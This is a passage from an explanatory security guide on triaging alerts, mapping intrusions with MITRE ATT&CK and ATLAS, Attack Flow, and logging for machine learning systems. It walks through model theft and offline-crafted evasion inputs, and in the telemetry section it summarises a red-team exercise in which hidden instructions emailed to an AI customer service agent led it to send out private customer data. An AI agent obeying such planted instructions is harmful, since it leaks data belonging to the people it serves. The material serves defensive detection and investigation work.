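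In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool had spotted the malware, and that the security team in Bangalore had passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. A flat log sorted by severity works well for an alert like this, provided that somebody acts on the top line. Better links between alerts would not necessarily have led anyone to act.

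A flat log may also be enough for a small organisation with a few dozen alerts a day, because one analyst can read them all and remember last week's. It may be enough for an attack that ends within minutes too, because its alerts appear next to one another. But even a decisive alert shows only one step of an attack, and the team still has to find out how the intruder got in.

### Joining alerts without a matrix

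The simplest way to join alerts is to group those that involve the same account or machine within a certain time. Many SIEMs can do this with correlation rules, such as one that raises an alarm when three different rules fire on one machine within a day. The staff whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted such alarms more than those from any single tool, partly because they had written the rules themselves to fit their own network. But someone has to choose the time limit. The data scientist's stolen account from the start of this section would produce three separate alerts under a one-day limit. A one-month limit would group them, but it would also create a group for nearly every busy employee.

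Risk-based alerting, a method popular among users of the SIEM software Splunk, adds points for each alert to a risk score for an account or machine, and an analyst looks only when the score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might not deserve attention individually, but together on one machine they could mean that malware is stealing data. Some organisations have reported large benefits, including an 80% reduction in alerts, but these are individual success stories.

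Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. They took eight sets of alerts, each a mixture of real and false ones, and ranked the alerts in several ways. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages were:

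- Severity of the rule: 0.72
- Number of alerts on the same machine or address within a minute: 0.81
- Number of different rules that fired there within an hour: 0.87
- A weighted combination of five methods: 0.92

The researchers tested the combination on each dataset using weights derived from the other datasets. Used alone, the remaining two methods, which favoured rare alerts and alerts without a regular rhythm, did not do significantly better than chance.

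Counting different rules probably works well because a misconfigured program may set off the same rule thousands of times, whereas an attack with several steps is more likely to set off several rules. In one dataset with 44 real alerts among 9,186, an analyst who read the top 10% of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 when reading in order of severity. In another dataset, the analyst would have found 50 of 51, compared with about eight. Severity alone was almost perfect in two of the eight datasets, which supports the case for a flat log in some environments, but it was at or close to chance in three others.

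These results are encouraging but come from rather artificial data. Only one dataset contained the ordinary activity of a real company, and the attack in it was simulated. Four datasets lasted less than two hours, so they can't show how well the method works on an attack that takes weeks. The best rankings also used alerts that came after the one being ranked, which in practice means waiting about half an hour. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average for the combination fell to 0.75. Attackers could also deliberately leave long gaps between their steps. Counting different rules doesn't solve the problem of the retraining job either, because that job sets off two different rules and so would move up the list.

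The third approach traces cause and effect using a provenance graph, which is built from detailed system records and shows which process, file or connection caused or fed which other. An analyst can follow the graph from an alert back to its origin. For the retraining job, both alerts should lead back to the scheduler that started it, so the analyst can dismiss them together. If they lead back to a login from an unfamiliar laptop, they deserve a closer look. The time between steps matters much less than in the other methods, as long as the records go back far enough.

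Tools such as NoDoze and DepImpact use such graphs to rank alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that these tools are less effective when attackers use legitimate system commands, because the resulting events look statistically normal. It also criticises current graph-based detectors for giving analysts thousands of unranked items. A graph can also trace an attack only through recorded events. If an intruder copies an access token and uses it from their own computer, the company's records may show no connection between the theft and the later requests.

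Stage labels could help here, because tactics give analysts a reason to compare alerts that share no account, time period or recorded cause. For instance, a suspicious login (Initial Access), a large read of training data (Collection) and the transfer of a model out of the company (Exfiltration) would make sense as parts of one theft, even if they happened weeks apart under different accounts. Stage labels can also be combined with risk scores. Many of the scoring rules that Uetz and colleagues found in use count ATT&CK tactics or techniques, but their datasets lacked consistent labels, so they could not test whether counting tactics or techniques works better than counting rules.

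Alerts with different tactic labels can still have the same cause. The retraining job reads data and changes a model, so its two alerts could easily fall under two tactics. An analyst who links alerts by stage still has to check whether one ordinary job caused them all.

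## How is an intrusion traced through the matrix step by step?

An analyst maps an intrusion by turning scattered observations into a list of attacker steps, each with a tactic and a technique. They collect the observations, describe each one in plain words, choose a tactic and then a technique, and note how sure they are and what else it could be. They then link the steps and look for missing ones. They may have to repeat the process several times, because a new record can change an earlier label.

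CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a guide to mapping attacks with ATT&CK. In 2023 it released a second edition and a tool called Decider. As Limmer explains in *Helping Cyber Defenders “Decide” to Use MITRE ATT&CK*, Decider leads users to a tactic, technique or sub-technique by asking them questions about what the attacker did. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* refers readers to CISA's guide and recommends putting events in chronological order before assigning techniques. Its advice is for people who map published reports of attacks, but most of it works for alerts too.

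### The Azure exercise

Microsoft's exercise against its own Azure service is a convenient example because it combines a conventional break-in with an attack on a model. MITRE divides it into eight steps in the ATLAS data file, where it is case study AML.CS0010:

| Step | What the team did | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | AML.T0000 |
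| 2 | Used a valid account to enter the network | Initial Access | AML.T0012 |
| 3 | Found the model file and the training data | Collection | AML.T0035 |
| 4 | Took both out of the network by conventional means | Exfiltration | AML.T0025 |
| 5 | Worked out misleading inputs offline | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0043.000 |
| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed API | AI Model Access | AML.T0040 |
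| 7 | Tried the inputs on the live model | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0042 |
| 8 | Sent the inputs again and achieved its goal | Impact | AML.T0015 |

The goal, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, was to disrupt the service.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) describes what appears to be the same exercise, based on a talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft. The target was a model that chose which physical machine would run each container or virtual machine users requested. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The team found requests that made the model put too much on one machine. It then logged in through a different account, sent those requests and ran programs that used a lot of processing power and memory, so other users' containers on the same machine stopped working.

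MITRE says the team found the model file, but Anderson says the team could read the training data and key parts of the data collection code, and used these to build its own version of the model, which was probably not identical to the real one. If he was describing the same exercise, step 5 should arguably include Create Proxy AI Model, and it's unclear whether the team ever took a model file.

Anderson also said the team worked offline because it didn't know what logging or monitoring Microsoft had attached to the live model. A real attacker could easily reason the same way.

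### A constructed alert log

The alert log below roughly follows the Azure exercise, but the company, names, times and amounts are fictional. The company rents out virtual machines. Its placement model predicts how much memory each new machine will use and chooses a server for it. On the evening of 20 March, server h-212 runs out of memory, and several customers' programs stop. An analyst looks back through the month's alerts.

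| Time | Severity | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Mar 02:00 | Medium | svc-retrain read the whole training set |
| 2 Mar 03:10 | Medium | svc-retrain wrote version 12 of the placement model to the registry |
| 3 Mar 09:12 | Low | ortiz logged in from a new device at 203.0.113.25 |
| 3 Mar 10:05 | High | scan-01 tried 600 ports on nb-04 |
| 3 Mar 10:20 | Medium | ortiz copied 6 GB from the registry and the training store to nb-04 |
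| 3 Mar 11:02 | Medium | nb-04 uploaded 6 GB to a file-sharing site |
| 12 Mar 14:40 | Low | lee ran network configuration commands on a laptop |
| 16 Mar 02:00 | Medium | svc-retrain read the whole training set |
| 16 Mar 03:10 | Medium | svc-retrain wrote version 13 of the placement model to the registry |
| 19 Mar 16:03 | Low | test-17 sent 40 placement requests in nine minutes from 203.0.113.80 |
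| 20 Mar 09:00 | Low | patel failed to log in five times |
| 20 Mar 21:15 | Medium | test-17 started 25 virtual machines |
| 20 Mar 21:40 | High | h-212 ran out of memory |

Six of these 13 alerts belong to the attack. Sorting by severity doesn't help much, because one of the two high-severity alerts is a routine security scan and the other looks like a hardware or capacity problem. A real log would have many thousands of lines between these alerts, so the analyst's job is far harder in practice.

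### From alerts to labels

The analyst starts with h-212 and collects everything connected to it, including records that raised no alert. The placement records show that all 25 of test-17's virtual machines went to h-212, and that each used far more memory than the model had predicted. The analyst therefore suspects the model was involved, searches for anyone who accessed its files, and finds that ortiz copied version 12 on 3 March.

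At this stage, the analyst's notes need to separate observations from guesses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense similarly advises analysts to choose reports that distinguish between facts, assumptions and assessments. For example, "ortiz copied 6 GB" is an observation, while "the attacker stole the model" is a conclusion that the analyst may have to withdraw.

Some alerts have ordinary explanations. A scheduler started all four svc-retrain jobs, scan-01 is on the company's list of scanners, and patel had forgotten a password. The analyst writes these explanations down so that a colleague can check them later if the account of the intrusion changes.

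The alert about lee is harder to dismiss. The commands, such as ipconfig, fall under System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) in ATT&CK. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls this technique ambiguous because its traces don't show intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* lists three types of context that can help, including the chain of steps around the event. Lee works on the help desk, and nothing else in the log involves lee or the laptop. If ortiz had run the same commands on nb-04 ten minutes after the strange login, the analyst would have good reason to label them as Discovery.

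Next, the analyst describes each remaining event without using the matrix's vocabulary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* warns against descriptions that only rephrase a technique's name, such as "exploits remote services". A better description specifies what the attacker did, to which system, and how. For the constructed log, "test-17 started 25 virtual machines, and the model put all of them on h-212" is much more useful than "evaded the model", and it would still be correct if the incident turned out to be an accident.

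The analyst identifies the tactic next, before the technique, because the technique alone doesn't show why the attacker used it. MITRE's own case studies list one technique, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), under at least three tactics. It comes under Impact in the Azure exercise, because misleading the model caused the disruption. It comes under Defense Evasion in an exercise against the antivirus company Kaspersky, where researchers got malicious files past a detector. It comes under Initial Access in the case of a fraudster who used forged identity documents to get past a face-matching system and claimed at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

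The analyst has to decide which matrix to take each technique from. MITRE uses ATLAS identifiers for every step of the Azure exercise, even the login. In a real investigation, ATT&CK is often more practical for conventional steps, because its entries come with detection strategies and the team's existing rules probably use its numbers. ATLAS is better for steps that involve the model. ATT&CK could describe the copying on 3 March as the collection of data from a repository, but that label would not show that the data included a model.

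Sometimes neither matrix has a suitable technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense works through a report by the security company Cisco Talos on an intrusion group called MuddyWater. The group's malicious documents could contact a web service that tells the sender when someone has opened a file. ATT&CK had no technique for this, so the Center named the step "Canary Token Execution". That is better than forcing the evidence into the nearest cell, which would misrepresent it.

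Finally, the analyst gives each label a confidence value. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Attack Flow, its format for recording attacks, requires a number from 0 to 100 and provides a scale for converting it to words. These numbers are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different numbers or a different label. They are still worth recording because a label alone doesn't show how certain the analyst was. In the MuddyWater report, for example, Cisco wrote only that it was "highly likely" that the documents had been the way in. Mapping that sentence to Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) loses the "highly likely" unless the analyst records it in the confidence value.

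The analyst's first attempt might look like this. The numbers express confidence that an attacker took the step for the stated purpose.

| Time | Observation | Tactic | Technique | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Mar 09:12 | ortiz logs in from a new device while the real Ortiz is on leave | Initial Access | T1078, Valid Accounts | 95 |
| 3 Mar 10:20 | ortiz copies version 12 of the model and its training data to nb-04 | Collection | AML.T0035, collecting AI files | 90 |
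| 3 Mar 11:02 | nb-04 uploads the same amount of data to a file-sharing site | Exfiltration | T1567, Exfiltration Over Web Service | 85 |
| 3–19 Mar | No record; inferred that the attacker prepares requests on the copied model | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0043.000, White-Box Optimization | 40 |
| 19 Mar 16:03 | test-17 sends 40 placement requests | AI Model Access | AML.T0040, using the model's API | 60 |
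| 19 Mar 16:03 | The same requests, as a trial of a prepared attack | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0042, Verify Attack | 40 |
| 20 Mar 21:15 | The model puts 25 of test-17's virtual machines on h-212 | Impact | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | 60 |
| 20 Mar 21:40 | h-212 runs out of memory and customers' programs stop | Impact | T1499, Endpoint Denial of Service | 60 |

One alert can need two rows. The 40 requests gave somebody access to the model and may also have been a trial run, though the analyst is less sure of that. At the end, the attack crosses from ATLAS, which covers the model's mistake, to ATT&CK, which covers the resulting outage.

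### Linking the steps

The three events on 3 March are easy to connect. The first two used the ortiz account, the upload came from the machine to which that account had copied the files, the amounts match, and everything happened within two hours. The amounts alone would be weak evidence, but it's hard to think of an ordinary job that would explain all of it while Ortiz was on leave.

Connecting 3 March to 19 March is much harder. The account is different, as in Anderson's exercise, and so is the machine. A correlation rule with a time limit of a day, or even two weeks, would miss the connection. The two outside addresses are close together, but they could belong to a commercial VPN, which thousands of unrelated people use to connect to the internet. The strongest link is the model. Somebody took a copy of it, and 16 days later somebody sent a set of unusual requests to the live version.

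Alternatively, an engineer might have accidentally overloaded a server while using test-17 to test the service under heavy load. The data theft on 3 March would then be a separate incident by someone who just wanted the data. The analyst should write this explanation down and look for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Searching for what is missing

Putting the steps in a table makes the gaps easier to see. Here, the table shows a theft, then 16 days without a suspicious alert, then odd queries to the same model. AI Attack Staging would fit between the theft and the queries. The company can't see work done on the attacker's own computer, but it can check whether the queries look prepared in advance.

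The API's request records are the obvious place to check whether the attacker had a copy of the model. If the attacker had no copy and was searching by trial and error, the early requests should mostly fail, with small changes from one to the next. An attacker with a copy could send requests that succeed from the start. MITRE would label the trial-and-error search differently, as AML.T0043.001, which it used for an exercise in which a team kept altering an image until the model got it wrong.

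Suppose the records show that the model badly underestimated 36 of the 40 requests, including the first, and the analyst finds no similar requests from any account earlier in March. This makes a prepared attack much more likely, although an insider who knew the model well could have produced the same pattern.

The registry still holds the old versions, so the analyst can also run the 40 requests through them. Version 12, the stolen one, misjudges all 40. If version 11 does much better, that suggests somebody tailored the requests to version 12. If it does just as badly, the requests probably exploit a weakness that all the versions share, and the test provides little evidence about the theft. Suppose version 11 misjudges only 22. That result, together with a message from the engineers that nobody on their team had used test-17 that week, might raise the analyst's confidence from 40 to about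 75 that the attacker prepared the requests offline.

To fill another gap, how the attacker got Ortiz's password, the analyst checks Ortiz's email for phishing and the login records for earlier attempts. They also need to find out how the attacker got into test-17. Its password may have been in a notebook on nb-04, in which case the logs might show ortiz opening that notebook. Nobody would have had much reason to check any of this while h-212 looked like a server with too little memory.

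The mapping also changes the response. For a stolen password alone, the team could reset it, close the attacker's sessions and check what else the account had accessed. But the attacker has a copy of the model and can keep using it to prepare requests after Ortiz's password is reset. The team therefore also has to disable test-17 and consider replacing or retraining the placement model.

Retraining may not be enough. In the constructed case, the company had already retrained the model on 16 March as part of its normal schedule, and requests prepared on version 12 still worked on version 13. This case is fictional, but there is some real evidence that such attacks carry over between models. In the Kaspersky exercise, most of the files researchers designed to fool a proxy model also fooled the real detector. A new placement model trained on much the same data could therefore have many of the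 same weaknesses. Before releasing it, the team should at least test it on the 40 requests and variations of them.

Dark Reading reports that Anderson suggests a simpler precaution, checking that the model isn't assigning more than the hardware can provide. A fixed limit on how much the model may put on one server would have protected h-212 regardless of which version the attacker had copied. The company would lose some efficiency, because the model's purpose is to place machines tightly.

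### Steps that never happened

Looking for missing steps can also lead analysts to fill gaps by guesswork, especially when a well-known case study includes a step there. MITRE's record of the Azure exercise starts with reconnaissance, so an analyst who noticed the resemblance might add Search Open Technical Databases at the top of the constructed case. Nothing in the evidence supports this. The attacker could be a former employee who already knew about the model, or could have found the model by chance after stealing the password.

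The two versions of the Azure exercise show how this could affect the response. Suppose ortiz had copied only the training data. An analyst who used MITRE's record as a template might assume that ortiz had copied the model file too and that the matching alert was missing. The company would then replace the model and believe the attacker's copy was out of date. But an attacker with the data could have trained their own version, as Anderson described, and a replacement trained on the same data would probably resemble it, so restricting access to the training data would be more urgent than replacing the model.

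Published case studies can mix what happened with what could have happened. One in ATLAS covers ShadowRay, a series of attacks on computers running Ray, an open-source system for running AI workloads. MITRE classifies it as an incident and lists seven steps, including collecting AI models and replacing a victim's models with malicious ones. On collecting models, MITRE writes that adversaries "could collect" such files and that researchers saw several organisations' workloads running on the exposed machines. On replacing them, it writes that stolen access tokens "could allow" this. It reports stronger evidence for other parts of the attack, such as cryptocurrency miners on the machines. Someone who read only the step labels would think the attackers had done all seven things.

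Missing evidence is hard to interpret because the company may not have kept the relevant records, or may never have made any. That is a reason to leave the question open. An analyst who adds an inferred step should label it as inferred and note which record could disprove it. If no record could, the team should avoid basing an expensive decision on that step alone.

A long story can also seem more certain than it is, because each added step makes it more coherent. If the analyst is 80% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole story is right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The team can act on individual steps without believing the whole story. For example, it should disable Ortiz's stolen login even if the events of 19 March are unrelated.

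The MuddyWater example shows a careful way to map an attack whose goal is unknown. Cisco never obtained the final piece of malware, so it couldn't tell what the attackers wanted. Based on the group's past campaigns, the likely aims were espionage, theft of intellectual property, and ransomware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense included all three in its mapping but marked them as alternatives and used the confidence values to show they were uncertain. Anyone who later counts techniques across many attacks has to exclude such entries, or they will count three outcomes where there may have been only one.

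### Attack Flow

Many teams summarise an attack by colouring in the matrix cells for the techniques they found. This is quick to read and makes two attacks easy to compare, but it doesn't show the order of events. The coloured matrix would look the same if the 40 requests in the constructed log had come before the theft, even though the attacker then couldn't have used the stolen copy to prepare them and most of the analysis above would be wrong.

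The ATLAS data file lists the steps of the Azure exercise by technique number, so a casual reader may miss that the successful attack on the model, third in the list, came last. Each step's number and "leads-to" field show the actual order.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed Attack Flow to address this problem. The center's *Overview* opens with a 2015 remark by Microsoft's John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." The format stores an attack as a graph. It builds on STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so other security software can read the result. Haase (2025), in *Update on Attack Flow*, counted 34 example flows in the project's public library.

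According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a flow consists mainly of four types of object:

- An action is one use of a technique, such as copying the model from the registry.
- A condition describes the situation after an action and explains how it made the next one possible, for instance "the attacker has a working copy of the model".
- An asset is something that an action affects or uses, such as version 12 of the model or Ortiz's account.
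- An operator joins several paths. With AND, all of them must succeed before the attack can continue. With OR, one is enough.

An arrow from one action to another means that the second couldn't happen until the first had succeeded, so the analyst has to think about cause and not just order. Conditions can also branch, so the flow can show the attacker guessing common passwords if a phishing email fails to get a password.

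Drawing the Azure exercise this way shows a weakness in MITRE's record, where each step leads to the next. The record has step 5, preparing the inputs offline, lead to step 6, reaching the live model through its API. But the API was already exposed, so the team could reach it without the inputs. It needed both for step 7, trying the inputs on the live model. Attack Flow would show steps 5 and 6 as separate paths joined by AND before step 7. A defender could then see that closing the API to the attacker would have stopped the attack even after the theft, whereas resetting the stolen password at that point would not.

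For the constructed case, the analyst might record the flow as follows:

| Object | Content | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | Log in as ortiz | B |
| Action B | Copy version 12 and the training data | C |
| Action C | Upload the files to a file-sharing site | D |
| Action D | Prepare requests offline (inferred, confidence 75) | OR operator |
| Action E | Send 40 requests as test-17 | OR operator |
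| OR operator | Either path is enough | Condition F |
| Condition F | The attacker knows which requests the model will misjudge | G |
| Action G | Start 25 virtual machines, which the model puts on h-212 | H |
| Action H | Use up the memory of h-212 | End |

The OR operator preserves the less likely explanation that the attacker learned everything from the 40 requests. Version 12 would be an asset attached to actions B, C and D. If the team later concludes that D never happened, it can remove D without redrawing the rest. The flow also makes a gap in the investigation obvious, since no arrow leads to action E. The analyst still can't explain how the attacker got into test-17.

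Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced version 4 of *Attack Flow* in July 2026. It supports ATLAS alongside ATT&CK, so an analyst can use both in the same flow. Users can also tag each action, for example to show whether anyone detected it or the team still has to fix the weakness. The software suggests mitigations and detection strategies from ATT&CK.

Two of the new features need some care. One uses AI to draft a flow from a report, web page or plain text in a few seconds. The other, the Technique Inference Engine, suggests techniques that often occur with those already in the flow, using a machine learning model trained on threat reports and detection data. Analysts can add a suggestion directly as a connected action. A suggestion could remind them to check something they had overlooked, but they could also very easily add a step just because it is common in other attacks. Cunningham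 and Robbins tell teams to check the results against the source material, but give no figures for how often the drafts or suggestions are right. They describe the suggestions as ATT&CK techniques, so the engine may be least helpful for the steps between a stolen model and the first odd query.

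## Which steps of an attack on a machine learning system leave records?

The analyst in the constructed case could test the 40 placement requests on older versions of the model because the company had kept the requests themselves. Another company might have kept only a count of them. Most security teams already collect records of logins and file transfers, but the text of a model query or the details of an AI agent's actions may be missing unless someone chose to log them. The victim has no record of the steps that attackers carry out on their own computers.

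| Step | Who holds the record | What it must contain | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reconnaissance | Publishers and search services; the company, for files on its own servers | Network address, time, file requested | Anything the attacker read elsewhere |
| Login to a notebook or pipeline | Identity system; notebook server | Account, device, address, time, commands run | The person behind a stolen access token |
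| Read of the model registry | Registry or the file store beneath it | Account, model version, amount of data, destination | Copies taken directly from a server's disk |
| Change to training data | Data store; labelling tool | Who changed which examples, with old and new versions | Tampering before the company collected the data |
| Preparation on the attacker's machines | The attacker | – | Everything |
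| Query to the model | Serving interface or outside model provider | Account, time, model version, input, output | Text of the input and output |
| Tool call by an AI agent | Software that runs the agent; the system the tool acts on | Agent, user, tool, arguments, result | The text that led the agent to make the call |

### From reconnaissance to the training data

An attacker who reads a company's research papers leaves a record only with the publisher, if at all. MITRE notes that a company that hosts its own datasets or model files can learn something about who accessed them. But attackers can also find a company's servers without contacting them, so the victim's first record may be of the attack itself. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign whose operators looked up exposed AI servers in Shodan and Censys, two search engines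 for internet-connected machines. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, and attempts began within hours of a server appearing in the search results.

Logins are easier to trace because the identity system normally records the account, device and address. For a notebook, a web page where data scientists write and run code, the login record shows who opened it but not what they ran. Investigators also need the commands, since a user could log in and either read a dataset or copy it to another server.

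A model registry can record who downloaded which version if it requires a login. In one exercise in ATLAS, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet. The registries held more than 1,000 different AI models, which anyone could download without an account. A log of such a download would contain at most an address and a time. About 70% of the registries also let outsiders upload files, so their owners would need a fingerprint of each model file to tell whether somebody had replaced it.

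Attackers can also bypass the registry. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes a program that encrypts model weights and training data directly on a server's disk. It searches for about 180 file types, renames each file it encrypts, then deletes itself. A record of file changes on the server would show thousands of renamed files, even if the registry's log showed nothing unusual.

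Poisoned training data is harder to find. A version history can show that a stolen account changed 500 labels on a particular night, and the team can restore the old ones. But if a spam filter learns from users who click "not spam", an attacker's clicks look like anyone else's. An attacker may also have tampered with web data on a server the company never controlled. Records of where each example came from still help, because the team can remove everything from a suspect source without working out which examples are poisoned.

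### Queries, answers and tool calls

Some attacks on a model are visible only in its inputs. In an incident that MITRE dates to December 2022, researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial system for detecting phishing websites. The logos got past the model that checks whether a page imitates a known brand, although other parts of the system still flagged the pages. If the system had logged only its verdicts, the records would have shown correctly blocked websites but not that one of its models had failed.

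Tracing an attack on an AI agent requires records that connect what the agent read with what it did. In another exercise, the security company Zenity emailed hidden instructions to a customer service agent it had built for the test. The agent retrieved private customer data and sent it out with its own email tool. The mail server would record an ordinary-looking message from an account that sends messages all day. To trace the attack, an analyst would need the incoming email, the documents the agent retrieved, and the recipient and text of the outgoing email.

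The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for telemetry so that different monitoring tools can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document searches and tool calls. Every record of a model call must include the operation type and the provider. It should also include the model's name and a conversation number when these are available, and preferably the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the input and output.

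The prompt, the model's answer, the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls are recorded only if a team opts in. With the default settings, the record of Zenity's attack would show that the agent ran a search and used its email tool, but not what the search found or whom the agent emailed. The fields listed for a model call also don't include the user account or client address, so a team has to add these or take them from another log.

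ATLAS recommends more logging than this. Its AI Telemetry Logging mitigation, as reproduced on the third-party site PromptRiskDB, calls for logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it adds intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. A company that keeps its monitoring tool's default settings could easily believe it follows this advice when it doesn't.

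The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels it "Development" and tells makers of existing tools not to switch to a newer version by default. A detection rule that expects the new field names could therefore miss records from an older tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

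Other standards cover logging more generally. HITRUST, a security certification organisation, links its audit-logging requirement for AI systems to a control on event logs in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The controls for deployed models listed by RAND, an American research institute, include continuous monitoring for unusual inputs or outputs, which is hard to do without looking at the text.

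### The cost of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving the text out by default. Prompts can contain medical details, source code or customers' names, and regulations may restrict who can read them. Prompts also take up a lot of space. The input field holds the chat history sent with each request, so a log may store the same text many times. If each of 20 requests adds one page and repeats all the earlier ones, the log will contain 210 pages of input from a 20-page conversation.

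For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. An analyst can then see the pattern of requests and ask for the text of one suspicious conversation. This protects privacy better than giving the whole security team access to every prompt, although the separate store becomes an attractive target for attackers.

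Deleting the text early also limits an investigation. In the constructed case, the analyst searched for similar requests from the start of March. If the company had deleted inputs after 14 days, an analyst working on 20 March could have gone back only to 6 March. Keeping a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, would reveal exact repeats without storing the text. But changing a single character produces a different hash, so hashes wouldn't reveal an attacker who was gradually adjusting an input.

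Where the company stores the records also matters, and a copy of the log on a separate system is much safer. MITRE describes an exercise in which researchers took access tokens from the memory of chatbot desktop applications. An attacker with such a token could alter the user's conversation history to cover their tracks. AI gateways, through which a company's programs reach its models, are convenient places for logging, but attackers break into them as well. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that included exploiting LiteLLM gateways and stealing credentials.

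### Traces that cannot show intent

Even a complete record may not show why somebody did something. The constructed log, for example, didn't show why the help desk ran its network commands, and better logging of the same commands wouldn't have helped much.

For such ambiguous techniques, Feffer and colleagues suggest adding context, which they divide into three types:

- Peripheral context comes from outside the network, such as a warning that attackers are targeting the company's industry. It is most useful for steps before a break-in.
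- Chain context comes from other techniques that occur before, during or after the ambiguous one.
- Technique context comes from the event's own details: who acted, what they did, when, and where in the network.

Defenders can then combine these signs in two ways. Direct correlation requires a specific set of actions that depend on one another, so it suits a known attacker or tool. In loose correlation, defenders look for several suspicious actions linked to one user or machine, in any order. Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of strict sequences often outweighed the benefits.

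This only works if the company has the necessary records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* explains how to find the smallest sufficient set. A team lists the malicious and harmless uses of a technique, studies how attackers carry it out, and identifies what distinguishes malicious use from harmless use. It then matches those differences to log sources, removes any sources that add little, and tests the rest by imitating the attack. The final list includes individual fields as well as logs, and marks sources that are useful only in combination with others.

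When several sources would work, a team can rank them with a confidence score. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* uses seven metrics: fidelity, noise level, timeliness, context, coverage, robustness and cost. "Coverage" means how many variants of a technique a log can reveal, not the share of a matrix that a team has rules for. Cost is optional, and *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) keeps it separate from the total because it depends so much on the organisation.

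The method was developed for ATT&CK techniques, so using it for attacks on models extends it beyond its original purpose. Its benefits are also still uncertain. Cunningham and Feffer give no figures on whether higher-scoring logs lead to better detection, and they ask teams to try the method and report how their false positives and missed detections change.

### A thief or a busy customer?

Suppose a company sells access to a model that sorts complaints by topic. One customer, a retailer, usually sends 2,000 queries a day but sends 300,000 over one weekend. Somebody may be extracting the model, or the retailer may be working through a backlog.

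The source and content of the queries could help distinguish a backlog from extraction. A backlog is more likely if they come from the retailer's usual servers and contain complaints about its own products, while extraction is more likely if they come from a new address and cover every topic evenly, including ones irrelevant to a retailer. A steady rate all night is weak evidence for either, because an automated program could be sending the queries in both cases. A backlog would explain both the volume and the hours, so the two together add little evidence of extraction.

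Earlier and later events may also help. If the retailer's API key appeared in public code on Friday and a new address started using it on Saturday, direct correlation would connect the leak to the queries. A sudden drop in queries afterwards could mean that the thief now has a working copy, or that the retailer has finished its backlog.

The company could score three possible log sources as follows. These illustrative scores use the Center's scales, on which a higher number is always better.

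| Metric | What a high score means | Daily usage totals | Request log without text | Full inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (1–4) | Rich details that lead to related events | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise level (1–5) | Few harmless events to sift through | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Timeliness (1–5) | Records arrive quickly | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Context (1–5) | Helps separate malicious from harmless use | 2 | 3 | 4 |
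| Coverage (1–5) | Reveals many variants of the technique | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robustness (1–5) | Attackers can't easily avoid leaving the trace | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total (maximum 29) | | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Cost, separate from the total | | Low | Moderate | High |

Keeping the full text is only two points better, which may not justify the cost and the privacy risk. The company might keep the request log for everyone and the text for only a random sample of queries. That sample would often be enough to distinguish complaints about shoes from text on every subject.

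The total also doesn't show what each source is good at. If the request log arrived instantly and the full text took hours, both would score 17. But faster delivery wouldn't make the request log better at showing intent, so a team trying to determine intent should look at the context score before the total.

An attacker could easily evade these logs, for example by spreading the 300,000 queries over 100 accounts that would each look like an ordinary customer's. Even the full text may show only that the queries would be suitable for training a copy, not that anyone is training one. Limiting the account's query rate and phoning the retailer are sensible steps for the company under either explanation.

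### ShadowRay

The ShadowRay attacks on Ray servers show how long evidence can go unread. Ray spreads AI work over a group of machines, called a cluster. Users submit code through its Jobs API, which did not check whether they had permission. Anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could therefore run code on the cluster.

Researchers reported this weakness, CVE-2023-48022, in late 2023 together with four others. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four but disputed this one. It considers running users' code a feature and expects users to keep Ray on a controlled network. According to Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, many scanning tools ignored the disputed entry, so users had no warning that their servers were exposed.

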